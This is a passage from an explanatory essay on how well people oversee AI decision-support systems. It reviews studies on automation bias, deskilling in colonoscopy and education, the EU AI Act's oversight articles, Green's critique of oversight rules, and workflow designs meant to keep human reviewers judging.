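A manager who looks only at the total number of mistakes would see no change, although the reviewers now catch 32 fewer AI errors. If all mistakes are equally costly and the reviewers' answers are final, the company is no worse off. But suppose that letting an AI error through costs $1,000, because a dangerous plan goes ahead, and overturning a right answer costs $100 in wasted time. The reviewers' mistakes then cost $146,000 without help and $174,800 with it.

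The company also loses a warning sign. When reviewers and the AI disagree, someone can take a second look. Reviewers and the AI are both wrong on 126 questions when the reviewers work without help, and on 158 when they have help. Comparing their answers would not reveal these errors.

Disagreements are useful only if someone can tell who is right. In the study, a perfect judge choosing between Gemini's answers and those of unassisted people would have been right 76.6% of the time, compared with about 71% if the people had Gemini's help. No such judge exists, however, and Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, and human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and the AI was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

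People who had Gemini's smaller questions were slightly more accurate than either Gemini or people working alone, so the questions did help if the choice is simply whose answer to use. These people were worse only at catching Gemini's mistakes, which is the usual reason for having an overseer.

### When unused skill fades

Catching errors also takes skill, and people may lose it if an AI does the work they used to practise on. For the developer in the earlier example, checking an agent's code was worthwhile if more than 2% of changes were faulty. If she loses practice and catches only 30% of faults instead of 60%, that threshold rises to 4%. With 3% of changes faulty, checking used to be worthwhile but would now lose her money, and if she stops, she gets even less practice.

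The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

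The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Doctors used to seeing highlights might search less carefully without them but still be able to recognise an adenoma, and old search habits may be easier to restore than lost skill.

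A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% afterwards, but neither group's change was significant.

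The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian figures are uncertain enough that experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't raised these doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have depended on it much.

Students face a different risk, because they may never learn the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds,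 who probably had less access to chatbots.

The researchers then looked at supervised college placement tests. Over the same period, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use a chatbot. A change in the curriculum would not easily explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

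This evidence is indirect. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and the learning records and test results come from different groups of students. The supervised result rests on 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. A randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) gives more direct support. Among about 1,000 high-school students, those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it.

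None of these studies directly tested whether less practice makes people worse at checking an AI. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors find growths themselves, not how often they catch an AI's mistakes. But doctors need to be able to find growths themselves to notice when the AI has missed one.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include programs that help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that provide them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

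- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. When a system identifies people by remote biometrics, such as facial recognition, Article 14 generally also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

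These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 cover most of the steps an overseer has to take, but they mainly address her ability to take them. A caseworker may have a clear screen, good training and the power to override, and still approve every recommendation unread. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The warning in Article 14 also covers only one kind of disengagement, the tendency to rely too much on an AI, and omits the tendencies to dismiss its advice unread or to hold to one's own first answer.

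Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

### How oversight can make a bad system look safe

Ben Green's main objection is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm when the oversight doesn't work. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials can use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

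Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials with discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it.

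A careful overseer of an accurate algorithm will agree with it most of the time, so frequent agreement doesn't show that nobody is overseeing it, though some guidance treats it as a sign of that. The judges show that people can disagree with an algorithm often and still make decisions worse. If an agency expects so many errors that it wants officials to override its algorithm regularly, Green thinks it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

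Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame onto the people overseeing the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet Green reports that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers overseeing such a system would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The officers in this case should have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

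Disengagement makes human oversight worse. An official who expects to take the blame for a system she can't change may look for the answer that is safest for her to sign instead of the right one. Her signature then lets the agency claim that a person reviewed the case.

Green also raises an objection that better overseers could not resolve. If a government shouldn't use facial recognition to watch its citizens at all, correcting every false match would only make the practice easier to defend. Experiments on oversight can't settle this objection because it is about what governments may do.

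### People do catch some errors

One objection to Green is that people sometimes oversee AI well. He himself mentions an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of child neglect and abuse. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff overrode many of these and were less likely to follow them than correct scores. Staff also had the details of each call and the family's records, so they didn't have to rely on the score alone. The lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed could likewise check each mark against the scan.

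The Parliament Magazine also cites drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time and users who spotted a chatbot's factual errors. These examples show that people can catch errors, but estimating how often they do would require knowing how many they missed.

Green also considers it unrealistic to ask people to check a system that usually predicts better than they do. The results from Shi and colleagues weaken this argument. An overseer can be useful without being more accurate than the AI, as long as she makes different mistakes. Unassisted people were less accurate than either model, yet on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

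But an overseer improves accuracy only if she corrects more wrong answers than she introduces. Out of every 100 questions, unassisted people correctly answered 12.7 that Sonnet got wrong, but missed 15.5 that it got right. Always replacing Sonnet's answers with theirs would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. An overseer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more harmful than the ones she adds.

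Green's evidence therefore shows that an agency can't assume oversight works just because a person is present. This is a narrower conclusion than his claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the system, the task and what else the overseer knows, so the agency has to check whether it does.

### Testing the overseers

Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, and then test the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case for using the algorithm, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring how officials use the algorithm.

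While the AI Act was still a proposal, the article in The Parliament Magazine recommended that it require randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems. Its author had run an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The final Act requires providers to test their systems, but it does not expressly require trials of whether overseers catch errors.

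A useful trial would compare the AI alone, officials alone and officials with the AI. It would count the AI errors that officials correct separately from the right answers they change to wrong ones, because a change in either may not show in the total. Each group would need to face about 125 AI errors for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 21% in the share that officials correct.

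This is difficult when the AI is rarely wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, each group would have to review about 12,500 cases to encounter 125 errors. The agency could plant errors in one of every five cases, so that each group needs to review only 625, but with errors that frequent, officials would catch a larger share than they do at work. A longer trial with fewer planted errors would be more realistic but more expensive.

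An agency would also have to repeat the trial, because some officials who pass before the system is introduced may, two years later, no longer know how to decide cases without it.

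## Ways of working that keep people judging

If a trial shows that a hospital's radiologists miss too many of a program's errors, the hospital could change when they see the program's advice, what else they see with it, or who decides when they disagree with it. Any of these changes can make people follow the program more or less often in general, or help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

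Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate these two effects with a short formula. They assume that people keep a first answer when the AI agrees with it, so advice matters only when the two disagree:

accuracy with advice = both right + (only the person right) × (1 − f) + (only the AI right) × h

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people accepted right advice about 34% of the time when their first answer was wrong (h), and wrong advice about 20% of the time when their first answer was right (f).

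Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 100 patients needs a follow-up. Alone, she is right on 75, and the program is right on 80. If their errors are independent, both are right on 60, only she is right on 15, only the program is right on 20, and both are wrong on 5. With average values of h and f, she would get about 79 right: the 60 that both got right, 12 of the 15 that only she got right, and 6.8 of the 20 that only the program got right.

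If she accepted ten percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, she would get 2 more films right but 1.5 others wrong. If the program were right on only 60 films, the same change would get her 1.5 more right but 3 others wrong. Whether people should trust an AI more or less depends on the AI, but being able to tell when it is wrong always helps.

### Judging before seeing the advice

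A radiologist who has to enter her own score before seeing the program's can't simply copy it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The most accurate group made their own predictions before seeing an algorithm's, and could then revise them. But in 36% of cases the person's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's worse.

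In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt a quick answer and make people think. Participants making choices about nutrition had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. However, their overall performance was no better, as Kornowicz (2024) points out in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*.

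A more demanding approach is to have people give their reasons. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage an imaginary portfolio with two assistants based on GPT-4o. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked for a written plan with reasons and then added comments to the plan, pointing out risks and gaps.

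With the second assistant, participants looked at the details of 20 of the 31 funds on average, compared with 13 when they got recommendations. They also spread their money over slightly more countries. But they took 17.5 minutes instead of 8.6, and spent about half of that time writing. With so few participants and no significance tests, the experiment gives a better idea of how much time the second assistant adds than of how much it helps.

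### Advice on request or after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on when to show advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a program that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Each experiment compared a delayed form of help with the same help shown immediately.

In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the program's answer, and they did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed the answer more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. By not asking, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed correct advice that would have helped. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with immediate advice.

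In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the program's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12% of the pairs the program got right and 20% of those it got wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt the program. But after requesting the score, they rejected the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less accurate. They may already have doubted the advice on those pairs, so the score did not necessarily cause these differences.

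In the third experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The German mammography software works in a similar way when a radiologist is about to call a suspicious image normal. The rates that Kokje and colleagues report give these accuracies:

| | Program right | Program wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
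| Final answer, with advice only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Answer with immediate advice | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |

The overall difference between the last two rows is not significant, but the differences in the other two columns are. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their third experiment suggests the opposite, since people with delayed advice did better when the program was right and worse when it was wrong. On about a quarter of the pairs the program got wrong, they had already made the same mistake themselves, so the advice gave them no reason to look again. When they were right and the program was wrong, they switched to its answer 16% of the time.

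The researchers based their conclusion partly on how often people agreed with the advice they saw. In the delayed condition, people saw advice only after they had disagreed with it, so a low rate of agreement there doesn't show that the program influenced them less.

### Explanations

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 participants in all. Three of the experiments tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong advice. Participants judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a management job. They received advice that they believed came from an AI, which was right for 12 of the applicants and wrong for 4.

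The first of these three experiments used heatmaps as explanations, colouring the words in each CV that seemed to influence the AI most. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming or felt rushed, so the researchers repeated the experiment without a time limit. They then tried simpler charts with one bar for each job criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. Such a chart could expose a mistake, for example if every bar was green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable.

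None of this helped people reject wrong advice. In the three experiments, people without advice judged 71% to 73% of the applicants correctly. People with advice judged 77% to 78% correctly when the advice was right and 61% to 63% when it was wrong. Explanations changed overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, which was not significant.

The charts did affect confidence. Compared with people who received no advice, people who received wrong advice were less confident when it came without an explanation and more confident when it came with the charts. The charts had removed a doubt that might have made them reconsider.

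Other studies have found that explanations help, so the type of explanation and the task probably matter. An explanation should be most useful when it makes checking the AI's advice quicker or more likely to succeed. A heatmap shows which words influenced the AI, but the recruiter still has to read the CV to find out whether the applicant has enough experience. The circles that the lung radiologists saw gave no reasons but showed them where to look.

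### Evidence for and against each answer

Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision-support systems should stop recommending answers. His "evaluative AI" would instead give evidence for and against each possible answer and let the person choose what to examine. With no recommendation to copy, the person would presumably have to weigh the evidence.

Kornowicz tested part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. For each of four individuals, participants estimated how likely the person was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. A simple statistical model supplied the AI's recommendations and evidence. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to £6.

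| Help from the AI | People | Average error (Brier score) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, but there was also no sign that it improved them. Evaluative AI made people slower than those without AI.

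In the evaluative AI group, 62.6% of participants reviewed the evidence for both sides in every round, usually opening the two sides within a few seconds of each other. The group consulted the AI much more often than people in the face-matching experiment, who asked for advice on about a quarter of the pairs. It is less clear how much they thought about the evidence. When describing how they had decided, the group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own examination of the case, although they may also have mentioned fewer facts because they had the AI to write about.

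Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) in which evaluative AI improved decisions without slowing people down. Their task was simpler: people classified house prices using six facts about each house, and could see some of the evidence from the start. In Kornowicz's experiment, the AI was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone (0.178 compared with 0.200), so even ideal use of it might not have helped much.

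### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning, which is very easy to add, is enough to make people check an AI's advice. Participants played doctors who classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each sample and was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. After 60 samples, participants classified 25 more without the AI.

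In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. While they had its help, they made these errors on the samples it got wrong:

- 29% if they heard nothing about its accuracy
- 20% if they heard that 80% of its recommendations were correct
- 13% if they heard that 20% were wrong

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. However, their experiment doesn't establish that this wording works better, because the difference between the 20% and 13% groups was not significant. Only the group told about wrong recommendations clearly did better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the samples with AI help.

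In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. After the AI was removed, people who had not been warned still misclassified about 28% of such samples, as if they had learned the AI's mistake, while people who had been warned misclassified about 14%. In a third experiment, people who received both a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

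This result is more encouraging than the research Green cites, in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions. But participants could do this task well without the AI, so they lost little by distrusting it. On a harder task, the same warning might make people reject good advice. The warning also appeared only once, in a session of 85 samples, and a radiologist who sees it every morning may soon stop reading it.

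### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen tried to make the system choose when to speak up. They trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions about defendants to recognise when an algorithm's prediction was likely to be more accurate than a person's. They then asked 1,096 people to make predictions for 50 defendants each. Everyone predicted alone first, and the groups differed in when they saw the algorithm's prediction:

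| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Accuracy score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| When it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The model showed its prediction in 37% of cases, and people did better with this selective advice than when they always saw the prediction. The last row shows how much a better model could add, but no real system could reach that score because it would have to know what each defendant will do.

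People were much more likely to adopt advice when they didn't always receive it, even when it came at random. Among people who got it at random, those who received it less often followed it more often. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect" and suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it. If so, selective advice could help people who discount good advice, much as abstention made self-rated financial experts more receptive in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues.

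Selective advice also preserved people's willingness to predict zero risk. Without advice, participants predicted zero risk of breaking release terms for 10.5% of defendants, and these predictions were especially accurate. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its predictions rarely did. Participants who received selective advice still predicted zero 11% of the time.

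But the improvement was uneven. Compared with people who always saw the algorithm's prediction, those given selective advice wrongly classed fewer harmless defendants as high-risk (23% instead of 38%) but missed more of those who did break the terms (51% instead of 42%). Training such a model also requires records of people's unaided judgements and of the true outcomes, which many hospitals and benefits offices don't have. And people can't notice that a prediction is wrong when the system withholds it.

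### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues avoid showing advice at all. Their "hybrid confirmation tree" works as follows:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and the majority answer stands.

If p is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's, the accuracy of the tree for yes-or-no questions is:

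accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. For the radiologist who is right on 75% of films and the program that is right on 80%, this gives 0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15, or about 86%. With advice in the usual form, she would be right on about 79%. She and the program disagree on 35 of every 100 films, so the hospital needs 135 human readings instead of 100.

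The formula assumes that all three make errors independently, but people often misread the same films that a program misreads. If errors were independent, the second person would be equally accurate whichever of the other two was right. When the first person and the AI disagreed in the ten datasets, the second person was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if the AI was wrong. With those rates, the tree's accuracy in the example falls from 86% to about 81%, which is only slightly better than ordinary advice.

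Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 judgements from earlier experiments, on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Nobody in these experiments worked this way. The researchers combined answers that people had given alone, so they couldn't see how a second person would behave if she knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. The tree also used up to 50% more human work, which may explain part of its advantage. A fairer comparison would give the same extra work to people who receive advice.

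The second person's accuracy also matters. The tree did slightly worse than advice when one of the less accurate people filled that role. When one of the most accurate did, it was 6 to 17 points better, depending on how good the first person was. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that junior staff judge first and senior staff settle disagreements. Everyone would also keep practising without AI, which may help preserve their skills.

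The tree is a poor choice for catching an AI's errors, though. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. It accepts every AI error that the first person also makes, and the second person often sides with the AI against a colleague who was right. Its overall advantage comes from the more common cases in which the AI is right.

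### Matching the remedy to the failure

In the 100-film example, a radiologist who copies the program gets 80 films right and corrects none of its 20 errors. If she had to judge each film first, and then accepted advice at the average rates, she would get about 79 right but correct 12 of the program's errors. That would be better if those 12 errors are more harmful than the new ones she makes.

A colleague who dismisses the program's advice without reading it gets 75 right. Making him enter his own answer first doesn't help him, because he already relies on his own answer. Seeing the program's record on films where they disagreed might persuade him to read its advice, but this kind of record might also make the radiologist who copies the program more confident in doing so.

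| What goes wrong | What may help | What may not help, or may make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts advice unread. | A first answer before the advice, or a warning | Explanations that make the advice more convincing |
| He dismisses advice unread. | Less frequent advice, shown when it is likely to help | Warnings about AI error |
| She considers the advice but gives it too little weight. | The program's record on films where they disagreed | A first answer, which gives her something to hold on to |
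| He considers the advice but can't tell when it is wrong. | Evidence that he can check quickly, or a second person | A general reminder to be careful |
| She defends her first answer to protect her standing. | A second person who settles disagreements without knowing whose answer is whose | A public record of how often she was wrong |

Requiring people to answer first doesn't always stop them from giving advice too little weight. The GPs who did this with a cancer calculator had all entered their own estimates first. The suggestion in the last row comes from coping theory, and none of these experiments tested it.

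Before choosing a remedy, a hospital could estimate h and f for its own staff by comparing their answers before and after advice. If both are high, people probably accept advice too easily, and if both are low, they probably hold on to their own answers. If h and f are close, people can't tell good advice from bad, and changing how much they trust it won't solve that.

### When people resist the extra effort

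Remedies that slow people down may annoy them, and annoyed people may work around the remedies. Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence of annoyance, as participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those designs also tended to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, although the second group may need the help more.

Other results are less discouraging. Investors in Reicherts and colleagues' experiment were evenly split between the assistant that made them write and the one that gave recommendations, even though writing took twice as long. Kornowicz found that people who opened evidence on request did not report a higher mental workload than people without AI. But participants in that study made only four estimates, and a radiologist who reads a hundred mammograms a day might mind spending an extra ten seconds on each.

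We can learn less about workarounds from these experiments, because participants had little reason to evade the design and little time to learn how. At work, a radiologist who must enter a score before seeing the program's could type "normal" every time and then copy the program's answer. The Kenyan clinicians may have found a workaround too, by learning to write notes that didn't trigger a warning. A hospital can look for such habits in its records. First answers that take only a second or two, or that became much less accurate after the rule took effect, suggest that people are entering them only to see the advice.

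The hospital can also limit the extra work to cases where it is worth the time. If a written reason takes one minute, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would spend 100 minutes writing one for each. If she had to write one only when she and the program disagree on whether to call a patient back, and that happens with one patient in ten, it would take 10 minutes. This rule would not prompt her to look again at mammograms that she and the program both got wrong, so the hospital would still need a second reader for a sample of the cases where they agree.
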